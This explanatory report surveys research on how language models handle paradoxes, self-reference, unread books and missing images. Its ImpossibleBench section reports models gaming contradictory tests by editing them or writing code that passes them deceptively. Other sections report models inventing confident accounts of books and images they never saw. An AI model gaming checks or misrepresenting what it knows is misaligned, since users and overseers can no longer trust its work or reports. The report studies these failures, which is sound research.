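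A sentence can refer to itself and still be grounded. "This sentence is true and 2 + 2 = 5" becomes false in the first round because its second half is false regardless of the first. "This sentence is true and this sentence is false" is ungrounded because the value of each half depends on the value of the whole. It can still consistently be called false, but not true, because its halves can't both be true.

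The three speakers' statements are also ungrounded. A's value depends on B's, B's on C's, and C's on both A's and B's, so all three stay unknown. Every starting guess except the solution ends in a loop. For example, if one guesses that all three statements are false and recalculates them together, only B's comes out true. The next round makes all three true, the next only A's, and the next only B's again. Someone tracing the statements this way could easily conclude that they contradict one another, but checking all eight possible assignments finds the solution.

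### Solvable systems that models call contradictory

In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) tested whether language models make this mistake. Earlier researchers had found that models were unreliable at solving puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. But all of those puzzles contained circular references, so the errors could have come from the circularity or from the difficulty of the puzzles.

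Bae built 144 circular systems of four, five or six named statements. The prompt explained four possible verdicts and asked for brief reasoning followed by one of them: true, false, underdetermined (both values are possible) or inconsistent (no assignment works). The main comparison used the 56 systems that had both a suitable non-circular version and exactly one solution, which means "inconsistent" is always the wrong verdict for them.

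Each of the 56 had two matched controls, which Bae calls twins. The grounded twin keeps the solution but breaks the circle by replacing some references with their correct values. For the three speakers, one could replace C's statement with "FALSE and TRUE", the values of its two halves in the solution. C's statement then becomes false in the first round, B's true in the second and A's true in the third. The constraint twin keeps the full logical problem but presents it as a list of conditions on named variables, such as "B or C, or both", without mentioning truth.

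The four models were open ones with 8 to 70 billion parameters, from Google, Meta and Alibaba. The table gives percentages of all answers.

| Model | "Inconsistent": circular | "Inconsistent": grounded twin | "Inconsistent": constraint twin | Correct: circular | Correct: grounded twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 62% | 4% | 4% | 17% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55% | 44% | 23% | 16% | 38% |
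| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 8% | 4% | 30% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13% | 1% | 5% | 64% | 98% |
| Average | 45% | 14% | 9% | 32% | 72% |

On average, the models wrongly labeled circular systems contradictory 31 percentage points more often than their grounded twins and 36 points more often than their constraint twins. The gap between circular systems and grounded twins was large in Gemma and the larger Llama, small but clear in Qwen, and too uncertain to establish in Llama 3.2 11B, which also labeled many grounded twins contradictory.

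Individual answers from these models were not very stable. When Bae regenerated 256 of them one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 had the same verdict as before. The gap barely changed, so the average is much more trustworthy than any single answer.

### Why unfamiliar wording is not the cause

Although models do worse on some odd inputs, surprising wording does not seem to explain why they made more errors on the circular statements about truth. All four models gave the circular prompts a higher probability per token (lower perplexity) than their grounded twins. If surprising wording were to blame, the grounded prompts should have caused more errors.

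Bae also matched the prompts more strictly. Bae made 13 versions of each grounded twin by changing the statements' names, sometimes to random strings of letters, which changed the prompt's probability but not its logic. For each model, Bae then looked for a version close to the circular prompt in both probability and length. The gap against these controls was 37 points. This result adds limited evidence, because in 159 of the 171 matched cases the best match was the grounded twin with its usual names. The gap was also larger partly because Qwen, whose gap is small, had matches for only 12 of the 56 systems.

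Half of the circular prompts described registers that were on or off instead of statements that were true or false. The gap was 32 points with this wording and 30 with the usual one, so the words "true" and "false" did not set off the error. Difficulty doesn't explain the error either. The constraint twins were harder than the circular systems, with only 18% of answers correct, but the most common wrong verdict on them was "underdetermined".

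These controls account for rare wording but not for rare answers. In ordinary text, statements that refer in a circle to one another's truth are probably called a paradox far more often than they are solved. A model that has learned to associate this circular pattern with the word "paradox" would make the same errors however the statements were worded. This would be familiar-form substitution, because the model would be treating the statements as a version of the liar paradox.

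Bae's more specific explanation is that models take it as a sign of contradiction when step-by-step propagation can't settle a sentence's truth value. A smaller test of 16 groups of self-referring sentences in plain English supports this. Some sentences were grounded, meaning propagation could settle their value, and others were not. Models called ungrounded sentences with a single consistent value inconsistent 23 points more often than grounded ones with the same value. Both kinds referred to themselves, so self-reference alone can't explain the difference. However, the gap was 38 points for false sentences and only 9 for true ones. Ungrounded false sentences tend to sound contradictory, like "This sentence is true and this sentence is false", so part of the effect may come from what they claim.

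The explanations based on familiar form and on groundedness are compatible. A model could have learned a rule such as "if the values never settle, it is a paradox" from discussions of the liar paradox, and that rule gives the right result for the liar paradox.

### Predictions about the models' internal states

Bae also looked for signs of the error in the networks' internal activity from before the models began to write their reasoning. For each model, Bae compared the activity produced by 64 true sums with that produced by 64 false ones. The average difference between the two gives a "truth direction". Activity further along this direction more closely resembles the model's response to a true sum, so it can be used to check whether the activity at the end of a question already points towards the correct answer.

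It often did for grounded twins, but it did not for circular systems. Bae had predicted this difference, which appeared in all four models. Two other results count against the natural conclusion that a model reports a contradiction because it has failed to find the answer.

The difference in how detectable the correct answer was came almost entirely from the 27 systems whose grounded twin needs only one round to settle the statement. In the other 29 systems, whose twins need two to four rounds, the correct answer was about as hard to detect in the twin as in the circular system. But the gap in false reports of contradiction was 31 points in both groups. The answers of constraint twins were also barely detectable, yet these twins led to few false reports of contradiction.

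Three other predictions failed. Bae had expected the last third of the network's layers to revise the internal state more for circular systems, as if the computation had not settled, but found no reliable difference. Bae also expected attention, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens, to spread more widely for circular systems, but it spread slightly less. If ungrounded statements about truth were all that mattered, constraint twins should have resembled grounded twins internally, but they did not.

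Bae trained a program on 15 of these internal measurements to pick the circular system out of a pair. It was almost perfect when trained and tested on the same model, but when trained on the other three models and tested on Gemma, it nearly always picked the wrong system. The behavioural result is therefore much better established than any explanation of it. The models may also hold the correct answer in a form that a direction derived from sums can't reveal, or they may compute it only while writing.

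### Calling too many things paradoxes

In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) found a similar bias with better-known material. Lee took 17 cases from philosophy and linguistics and wrote four versions of each, plus a coherent statement on the same topic for each case, making 85 prompts. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, had to label each prompt as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined.

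| Correct label | Number of prompts | Labelled "paradox" by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Paradox | 32 | 31 |
| Contradiction | 24 | 12 |
| Underdetermined | 12 | 7 |
| Coherent | 17 | 8 |

The model recognised 31 of the 32 paradoxes, but it used the label 58 times, so 27 of those uses were wrong. It labelled almost half of the coherent statements as paradoxes, including "A square is drawn inside a circle" and a description of a barber who shaves customers on request but not himself. The barber description shares much of its vocabulary with a famous paradox about a man who shaves exactly those villagers who do not shave themselves.

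Some of the labels are debatable. One of the statements labelled coherent is "The previous sentence is false", which is odd on its own. Lee accepts that the four-way score depends on how one draws the categories. The study also covers only one small model and one prompt template.

Lee found that the model's internal activity held information not fully reflected in its answers. A simple classifier trained on that activity distinguished coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 79%, while the model's own answers scored 67%. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two groups, so always giving the same answer scores 50%.) Classifiers given only the words or the length of the prompts did little better than chance. But Lee wrote every coherent statement in the set as a control, so the classifier may have picked up some other feature the controls shared.

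A test made up only of real paradoxes can't detect a model's bias toward calling circular statements inconsistent. The four models in Bae's study called 64% of the circular systems with no solution inconsistent, which alone would suggest moderate skill, but they also said this of 43% of the systems with one or more solutions. ParaSuite, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in 2026, tests whether models can identify and explain the contradiction in a paradox. A good explanation is harder to produce by habit than a one-word verdict. Still, a model that explains the liar paradox well may also explain a contradiction that isn't there, so it would be useful for any such test to include similar statements that have a consistent solution.

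### Larger and newer models

The error rates from these small open models probably don't carry over to the frontier models of late 2026. A system of six statements has only 64 possible assignments of true and false. A reasoning model can check them one by one, and a model that can run code can do the same with a few lines. Bae's models had to keep their reasoning short, and none was among the strongest of its time. Qwen, the most accurate of them, also mislabeled solvable systems as inconsistent far less often than the others.

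The 70-billion-parameter Llama made the error about half the time, so size alone did not remove the problem. A frontier model could plausibly still make it when answering quickly, or when the circular reference is hidden in a long contract or set of rules and nothing prompts the model to check for a solution. Wrongly calling a contract or set of rules paradoxical could matter more than making the same mistake in a puzzle, because someone might throw out rules that work.

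Rewriting the rules as formal conditions, without any mention of truth, made Bae's models less likely to report contradictions that didn't exist. But the share of real contradictions they correctly reported fell from 64% to 16%. Bae suggests translating such rules into conditions and passing them to a separate program that solves logical constraints exactly.

### Moore's paradox

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is not a contradiction, since it could be true of someone in a room without windows. But nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining normally implies believing it. This is called Moore's paradox, after the philosopher G. E. Moore.

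Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested Moorean sentences on 11 open models and Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's current small model. They used 200 everyday facts, such as a side gate being closed, and asked whether it made sense for a speaker to say each sentence. Like people, the models generally rated Moorean sentences below coherent ones and above outright contradictions. They did not accept the sentences more often when the wording changed or other material separated the two halves, so they had not just memorised one string of words.

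The researchers then kept the sentence the same and changed the situation. A teacher asks Robin to read "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet, and Robin adds "but I don't believe that" as a comment. This makes sense, because reading a line aloud doesn't commit anyone to believing it. With reasoning switched on, the models accepted the sentence 53 points more often than when Robin asserted it. The classroom setting had little effect on a Moorean sentence that was not on the worksheet, so the models were responding to the reading and not merely to the teacher and the worksheet.

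This is a much better result than the ones for circular statements, and it involves a change that reverses the usual answer. It is less clear how the models got there. One way would be to work out what Robin must believe. A listener who does this considers each state of mind a speaker might be in and asks how likely someone in that state would be to say the sentence:

P(state | sentence) is proportional to P(state) × P(sentence | state)

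By Bayes' rule, a listener who hears the sentence should rule out any state in which the speaker would never say it, because the probability of the sentence given that state is zero.

To check whether the models did this, Zheng and colleagues asked each one two separate sets of questions: what Robin would say in each of 12 states, and which states Robin might be in after saying a given sentence. The answers were often inconsistent. Suppose Robin has seen good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but still believes it is not. When asked what Robin would say, most models ruled out "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe it is" and expected Robin to call it unsafe. But when told that Robin had said the Moorean sentence, they treated this same state of mind as a likely explanation. Reasoning made such inconsistencies more common in every family of models.

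The models may instead be recalling a known rule about assertion. They often applied one in their written reasoning, and the Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning texts. The researchers point out that such texts aren't a reliable record of how a model reaches its answer, but recalling a rule would explain both the good scores and the mismatches. Philosophers have also written about reading a Moorean sentence aloud, so the models may have learned that exception along with the rule. A situation that the literature doesn't discuss would be a harder test.

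### Sentences about their own words

Most self-referring sentences are not paradoxical. "The number of words in this sentence is nine" is true, as counting confirms. Thrush, Moore and colleagues (2024) collected 200 openings of self-referring sentences in *I am a Strange Dataset*, each with one ending that makes the sentence true and one that makes it false. For "The penultimate word in this sentence is", the correct ending is "is". The tempting but wrong ending is "sentence", which was the second-to-last word before the ending was added.

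In a January 2024 test on self-referring statements, GPT-4 scored between 59% and 66%, depending on the method, where guessing would give 50%. Other models scored close to 50%, and people scored between 89% and 93%. One of the test sentences claims that all of its words are repeated, although the last two are not. GPT-4 judged the claim to be true.

Thrush and colleagues rewrote 95 of the pairs so that the claim was about "the following sentence", to test whether self-reference was the obstacle. Most models still did little better than chance, so counting and locating words was too hard for them even without self-reference. GPT-4 did somewhat better on the rewritten pairs by every measure, but only one difference, of 12 points, clearly exceeded the margin of error.

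These scores are nearly three years old, so they are weak evidence about current models. They are still useful for interpreting failures, because a model may give a wrong answer about a self-referring sentence for reasons unrelated to self-reference. For example, models process text as tokens, which makes counting words or letters difficult even in an ordinary sentence.

### Instructions that contradict each other

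Contradictions also turn up in practical work, for example when a programmer asks for one thing and the program's tests require another. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such conflicts on purpose by altering the tests for existing programming tasks. In some tasks, a single test required a wrong result, such as 5 from a function that should return 4. In others, the tests required both 4 and 5 for the same input.

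No program that follows the written specification can pass these tests. The researchers told the models to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, so they counted every pass as cheating. On realistic tasks involving several files, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases with one wrong test and 54% of cases with directly contradictory tests. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong test, it cheated in 2.9% of cases.

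Some models edited the tests, against instructions. Others found ways to satisfy both demands. For example, a program can count how often the tests have called it and return 4 the first time and 5 the second, or it can return an object that counts as equal to anything. Such solutions pass the contradictory tests but leave the program useless.

The models could often tell that something was wrong. When the researchers let them flag a task for human attention and end the session, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. This option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less. Prompt wording also had a large effect. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when told to pass all the tests and 1% when told to stop and report any flaws.

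These models are from 2025, and the rates may have changed a lot since. This resembles the pattern with unanswerable questions, where models identified a problem in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Zhong and colleagues found that letting models retry after a failed test slightly increased cheating, perhaps because each failure made an honest pass seem less likely.

### Reports of inner conflict

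When someone asks a chatbot how a paradox affects it, it may describe tension, discomfort or inner conflict. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) studied such descriptions in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the last of four experiments in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They wrote 50 paradoxical tasks, such as planning the demolition of a city without harming any living being, and ended each by asking the model to reflect on whether the puzzle influenced "any internal sense of conflict or dissonance".

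Before seeing the paradox, some models were told to focus on their own focus and keep feeding their output back into their input. Others wrote about Roman history, generated ideas about consciousness, or received no earlier prompt. Another language model then rated how self-aware each reply to the paradox sounded, from 1 to 5. Replies after the focusing prompt scored highest, followed by replies with no earlier prompt, then those after the ideas about consciousness, and finally those after Roman history.

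The experiment shows that an earlier prompt can change how a model writes about itself in a later task. It is much weaker evidence that a paradox causes any conflict inside the model. All the conditions used the same kind of puzzle, so the experiment compared the effects of earlier prompts and did not test paradoxes against ordinary problems. The closing question also introduced the idea of inner conflict, and the rating measured only the text. A model trained on human text can describe being bothered by a paradox whether or not anything inside it matches the description, because people have written a great deal about how paradoxes bother them.

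Berg and colleagues do not claim that the models are conscious, and they acknowledge that a model might imitate human self-description without representing it internally as role-play. Their best argument against simple role-play comes from another experiment, in which they weakened or strengthened internal features of Llama 3.3 70B associated with deception and role-play. After the focusing prompt, the model claimed to be conscious in 96% of trials when these features were weakened and in 16% when they were strengthened. If the claims were an act, weakening the features should have made them less common. But this argument depends on what the features actually do, and the experiment tested claims of consciousness after a special prompt, not reactions to paradoxes.

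A model's denial that it feels conflict is not good evidence either. Developers train many models to deny having experiences, so "As an AI, I feel no conflict" may be a learned phrase, just as a description of tension may be.

Evidence from inside the network would be more informative, because it doesn't depend on the model's choice of words. Bae's measurements were not designed to study feelings, but they tested a related prediction, roughly that unresolved circular statements would leave the computation in late layers unsettled. The prediction failed in four small models. Berg and colleagues cite experiments in which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic altered a model's internal activity and checked whether the model could report the change. Researchers could similarly find activity that distinguishes unsolvable statements from solvable ones, switch it on during an ordinary question, and check whether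 the model reports a conflict that nothing in the text suggests.

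## Questions about books the model has not read

People often ask a chatbot about a book without giving it any of the text. The model then has to rely on a web search or on what it can recall from training. If the book is obscure, the model may have learned who wrote it and what it is about, but none of its contents.

### What a model can know about a book

Some books appear in full many times in a model's training data. For others, the data contains only reviews, summaries and study guides, or little more than the author's name, the period and the subject.

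| What the model has learned | What it can answer | What it has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| The text itself | Who speaks a particular line | Very little |
| Reviews and summaries | What the plot is and what critics thought of it | What happens to a minor character |
| Author, period and subject | What such a book would probably contain | Almost everything in it |

A model with only the knowledge in the last row can still write a fluent page about the book. Biographies of Victorian headmasters have much in common, so some of its guesses will be right.

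Training on a book doesn't guarantee that a model retains it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have used for training. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, and counted the passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is demanding, because a model that gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 80% would reach only 0.8^50, or about 0.001%.

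Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. When the researchers prompted it with the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the book. A model can also learn a book's plot without being able to reproduce its sentences.

### Filling in a missing name

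In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) devised a test called name cloze, which is hard to pass without having seen the text. They removed a character's name from passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained no other names, and asked the model to supply it. In one example, someone "dressed and hatted" comes in with a cup of tea, and nothing in the sentence points to the answer, Gerty. One of the researchers tried the test using only the passages and got none right. Always answering "Mary" would have scored 0.6%.

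They used 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020. GPT-4 gave these results:

| Book or group of books | Names correct |
|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 62% |
| Novels from before 1923 (average) | 24.4% |
| Science fiction and fantasy (average) | 23.5% |
| Bestsellers (average) | 3.3% |
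| Pulitzer Prize nominees (average) | 2.6% |
| Fiction in English from outside the US and UK (average) | 2.0% |
| Novels by Black authors (average) | 1.7% |

Even among bestsellers, GPT-4 could barely recall the text of most books. It scored higher on books whose sentences appeared more often in web searches. The correlation with Google results was 0.74 for books from before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones, most of which are still in copyright. For the copyrighted books, many of the matching pages were on review sites such as Goodreads or study sites such as Course Hero and LitCharts. A model can therefore learn parts of a novel's text from quotations without training on the whole book.

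GPT-4 still answered questions about books it didn't know. When asked to date a 250-word passage, it always gave a date, and was wrong by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of the books it knew best and 14.5 years for the tenth it knew least. When it was asked to fill in a missing name and got it wrong, the name it gave was more likely to come from a book it had memorised than from one it hadn't.

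### Recognising a book in ten languages

An easier test, direct probing, gives the model a passage and asks for the title and author. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) used it alongside name cloze and a third test, which asks the model to continue a passage. The collection has 31,540 passages from 20 English-language books, each in ten languages: the original English, published translations into Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese, and machine translations into Sesotho, Yoruba, Setswana, Tahitian, Maithili and Malagasy. The researchers searched for existing translations of the books into those last six languages and found none.

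| GPT-4o's task | English originals | Published translations | New translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the title and author | 92.3% | 83.4% | 69.4% |
| Supply the missing name | 38.6% | 19.7% | 6.3% |

GPT-4o could not have trained on the new translations, so it must have connected them with what it had learned about the books in other languages. Recognising a book also took much less knowledge than recalling its text, since a name like Gatsby is almost enough to identify the book. When the researchers hid the character's name in the English passages, the average accuracy of all the models fell from 63.8% to 33.6%.

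On books published in 2024, which were probably too recent to be in the training data, the models named the title and author 0.1% of the time and supplied the missing name 1.5% of the time. Results also varied widely among the 20 older books. With English passages that contained no character names, the nine models recognised *Alice in Wonderland* 84 to 100% of the time, but *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, from 2006, only 0 to 43% of the time. All 20 books are bestsellers or classics, so models probably know less about an ordinary novel than these results suggest.

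The prompt told the models to guess even when uncertain. Of their wrong answers, 61% named another popular book and 39% were abstentions. The wrong titles often had a link to the language of the passage. For Yoruba, which is widely spoken in Nigeria, the most common wrong answer was *Things Fall Apart*, a Nigerian novel. For Setswana, it was often *The No. 1 Ladies' Detective Agency*, which is set in Botswana. Neither book was in the collection. The models did not recognise the text, so they guessed from the little they could tell about it.

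These tests have exact answers, but most readers ask looser questions, such as what a character is like or whether an author is being fair. An invented answer to such a question is much harder to detect.

### A biography with 2,000 copies

In 2026, someone wanted to test current models on a book they were very unlikely to have seen. In a local bookshop, the tester found *Doctor Fry*, a 1977 biography by Derek Winterbottom. Fry was headmaster of Berkhamsted School from 1888 to 1910 and then Dean of Lincoln. The publisher had printed 2,000 copies, and the tester could find no digital version. Several leading models' answers to preliminary questions suggested that none could access the text.

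The models answered questions about Fry himself well because they could piece together information from the web, so the tester asked about Winterbottom's writing instead. In the prompt, the tester claimed to have just finished the book's chapter on Fry's time teaching at Durham and asked what the model thought of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing abilities.

The model was GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in July 2026 according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026). The tester ran it at several levels of reasoning, from light to extra high. At the highest level, it replied that Winterbottom's assessment was slightly generous and that Fry was a capable school cricketer rather than an exceptional one. As evidence, it cited a school register that lists Fry in the cricket team in 1869 and 1870.

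The model's reply then attributed motives to the biographer. In this account, Winterbottom was using cricket to present Fry as energetic and physically confident, and a little exaggeration was to be expected from a writer who admired his subject. The tester, who had read the book, said that almost nothing in this reply matched what Winterbottom wrote. The replies at the other levels were much the same, and no reply at any level indicated that the model didn't have the text.

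The tester then added a sentence asking for humility and no unsubstantiated claims. Only the low-reasoning version's answer included a statement that it couldn't see the book and so couldn't reach a firm conclusion. The other answers kept their judgments and labeled them cautious or tentative. These labels hardly help, and may even mislead, because a tentative opinion of a passage still implies having read it.

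The test used only one book, one prompt with a single variation, and one family of models, and it didn't include a book the model knew for comparison. To reuse the question on later models, the tester has not published what Winterbottom wrote about Fry's cricket, so nobody can check the grading without finding a copy of the book. GPT-5.6 Sol's successor guessed far less on factual questions, so a newer model might well do better. The result is good evidence that a leading model of mid-2026 could make this mistake even with a great deal of reasoning, but it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

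The model could have replied honestly by declining to answer, or by stating that it had no access to the biography, reporting what the register shows, and asking the user to paste in the passage.

### A minor character in a famous novel

Models can also have trouble with questions about well-known books. A reader of Roberto Bolaño's *The Savage Detectives* asked ChatGPT to explain Heimito Künst, a minor character in the long middle part of the novel. Critics have written a great deal about the book, but they have little reason to mention Künst in a typical review.

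ChatGPT described Künst as an artist and placed his imprisonment in Latin America, neither of which the reader could find in the text. It also didn't recognise him as the man another character, Ulises Lima, brings to a friend's flat in Israel, although the novel names him. The reader had to point out that Künst narrates part of the book himself. The reader wrote fewer than 300 of the exchange's 10,229 words. At the end, the reader asked whether ChatGPT had a copy of the novel, and it said it didn't have access to the full text.

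Like the test with *Doctor Fry*, this is a single case. In one of the two failures, the model had information about the person but none about the biography. In the other, it had probably learned a lot about the novel and filled in a character who fitted it, since many of the novel's characters are poets who move around Latin America. The reader could correct ChatGPT only because the book was at hand. Someone who used the answers instead of reading the book would have had no reason to doubt them.

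### Invented titles by real authors

A model can also invent the book itself. In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried a supplement with a summer reading list. *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025) reports that the freelance writer who compiled the list had used AI and not checked the results. The list recommended two nonexistent books, *The Last Algorithm*, a thriller attributed to Andy Weir about an AI system that becomes conscious, and *Nightshade Market*, attributed to Min Jin Lee and set in Seoul's underground economy. WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* describes two more, an Isabel Allende novel about climate change and a Percival Everett novel about artificial rain in the American West. Only five of the 15 titles were real.

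The invented titles are believable because nearly everything around them is true. Weir does write science-driven thrillers, and Lee has written about Korean families. If the list had credited the thriller to Lee, more people might have noticed. The knowledge that helps a model recommend authors also makes its false titles plausible.

A made-up answer can still be useful. In *The teacher lies sometimes*, Sloan (2025) describes asking Claude for books on a fairly obscure subject. None of the six books Claude listed existed, but three of the authors were real, and one had spent a career studying the subject. Within minutes, Sloan had found real books to order.

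A reader who checks a few details of a model's answer and trusts the rest can be misled, because the details that are easiest to check tend to be common in the model's training data. Confirming that Fry played cricket at Durham in 1869, for example, is no evidence about what Winterbottom wrote. Spot checks work well with a human expert, whose accuracy on one point is usually some evidence of accuracy on the next. With a model, it is better to look up the most specific claim in the answer, such as the book's title or a quotation from it.

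### Images that nobody attached

A similar failure occurs when a model answers questions about a missing picture. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported results on questions about scientific charts with the charts removed. Its older model o3 gave answers that OpenAI classed as deceptive in 87% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. On questions that required a web browser, when the browser didn't work, the rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5-thinking.

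OpenAI attributes the improvement to training. The company gave the model tasks that were partly or completely impossible, including requests with important content missing. Unlike a test that gives no credit for "I don't know", the training rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was at first more likely than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. OpenAI found that this was partly because some prompts set strict rules for the output, such as requiring a single integer. The model could not both follow such a rule and explain that the image was missing, and it tended to follow the rule.

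In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found the problem in a wider range of models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote questions about pictures in 20 categories, from everyday scenes to medical scans, and sent them without the pictures. On average, the models described details of the missing pictures with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions common in tests of image understanding raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

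These rates may differ so much from OpenAI's 9% because OpenAI asked only about charts and had trained GPT-5-thinking on similar requests. That training may not have carried over well to other kinds of picture.

When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose scans and skin photographs that they had not provided, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or declined to answer. Its common answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

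On six standard tests of image understanding, four leading models also kept an average of 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy when the researchers withheld the images. The wording of a question often reveals the answer, much as the word "Durham" led GPT-5.6 Sol to a relevant school register. A correct answer about a book is equally weak evidence that a model knows the text, unless general knowledge isn't enough to answer the question.

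### When searching the web helps

A search can easily expose an invented title, since a real novel by a famous author has a publisher's page and reviews. It can also supply a fact that the model remembers badly. In *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, shubhamg asked Claude models which character takes a lie-detector test in an episode of *Seinfeld*. The answer is Jerry, but the test would suit George, the show's habitual liar. In the ordinary chat app, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got this right by searching. With search turned off, it was wrong in all 36 attempts, answering George 20 times and Elaine 16 times.

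A search tool helps only if the model uses it. In an experiment with a single question, shubhamg gave Claude models a dummy search tool, so the results show only whether they tried to look the fact up. Opus 4.8 tried to search in at most 17% of calls, depending on the settings, and gave a wrong answer from memory in roughly a third of all its calls. Its successor, Opus 5, tried to search in 8% of calls at low effort and in every call at high effort.

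For *Doctor Fry*, searching probably made matters worse. The text wasn't online, but the school register and Winterbottom's remarks on writing the biography were. GPT-5.6 Sol used this real evidence about the cricketer and the author's attitude to form an opinion of a passage it had never seen. The answer was still unsupported, but it now appeared to have sources, and readers who checked them would have found that they were genuine.

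If a model searches for a book's text and finds only pages about the book, it has good reason to tell the user that it can't comment on the wording.

### Whether the model can tell

These failures have two possible explanations. A model may be unable to distinguish an opinion it has inferred about a biography from one based on the text. Or it may be able to distinguish them, but answer without mentioning the difference because its training or instructions favour a direct answer.

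The evidence from missing images mostly supports the second interpretation. The presence or absence of an image is a plain fact about the input, and one round of training cut the rate of invented answers from 87% to 9%. GPT-5.2's trouble with prompts that demanded an integer also suggests that a required answer format can keep a model from admitting that an image is missing. But the training may have taught the model to check for an image as well as to admit that there was none.

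Asadi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 scored markedly lower when they told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they sent the same questions as though an image were attached. The reason is unclear. If the model had already been treating the image as absent, being told so should have made little difference, so perhaps it had not detected the absence. But an explicit request to guess might also make a model more cautious or less thorough, which would lower its score either way.

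Books are harder because nothing in the prompt indicates that the model hasn't read the text. The model has to judge how well it remembers the book, and a familiar name can suppress its usual tendency to decline. The *Seinfeld* study suggests that models differ in how they handle this. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, declined to answer in all 36 attempts, while Sonnet 4.6 always answered and was always wrong. Sonnet's answers were split between two characters, a sign of uncertainty that no single reply revealed.

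Repeating a question is therefore one way to detect a guess, but it doesn't always work. GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar accounts of Winterbottom at every level of reasoning, perhaps because it inferred each one from the same facts.

A model can also give a wrong answer when it has stored the right one. When asked plainly about the lie-detector test, Opus 4.8 was wrong in 1 of 180 attempts. But when shubhamg sent a message full of typing errors that correctly assumed the answer was Jerry, the model wrongly corrected it to George in 19 of 30 attempts.

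ChatGPT's admission that it had no copy of *The Savage Detectives* does not by itself show that it could tell this all along, because it might give the same reply about any copyrighted novel, including one it had memorised. Such an admission is evidence of self-knowledge only if the model makes it more often about books it has not read than about books it has. The same applies to the one version of GPT-5.6 Sol that admitted it couldn't see the biography.

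A researcher could separate the two interpretations by choosing 50 books on which a model has high name-cloze scores and 50 on which it has low ones. The researcher would ask the model about a specific passage in each book, first without any note and then with a note that "I don't have this text" is an acceptable answer. The numbers below are invented.

| Condition | Admissions for 50 known books | Admissions for 50 unknown books |
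|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 1 | 2 |
| With the note, if the model can tell | 4 | 43 |
| With the note, if the model can't tell | 24 | 25 |

In the second row, the note gets the model to express a distinction it could already make. In the third, it only makes the model express less confidence about everything. The two groups would have to include equally famous authors, or the model could produce the second row's result just by recognising names. A new book by a well-known writer would be a useful test item. Srivastava and colleagues' books from 2024 included a collection by Stephen King. Any model would recognise his name, but the models had probably never seen the new stories.

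If the note made no difference, the model might still contain a signal that the text was missing but be unable to use it in its reply. With an open model, researchers could look for this signal inside the network and strengthen it, as they have done with the signals for unfamiliar names. They could then check whether the replies began to acknowledge that the text was missing.

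## Reading an unfamiliar text supplied in the prompt

GPT-5.6 Sol had to guess what *Doctor Fry* contained because nobody had given it the book. Pasting a text into the prompt removes that problem, but a model can still misread the text. The text may contain invented words or grammar, or it may use ordinary language in an unusual way, as when the narrator of a story hides something from the reader.

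### Invented words in English sentences

In Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", from *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871), "slithy toves" gyre and gimble "in the wabe". Alice can't explain the poem after reading it, but she gathers that somebody killed something. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, point out that the poem contains many clues to its meaning. Much of it is ordinary English, including "He left it dead". Some of the invented words contain pieces of real ones, such as "slithy", which combines parts of "slimy" and "lithe". The grammar is also English, so "wabe" has to be a noun.

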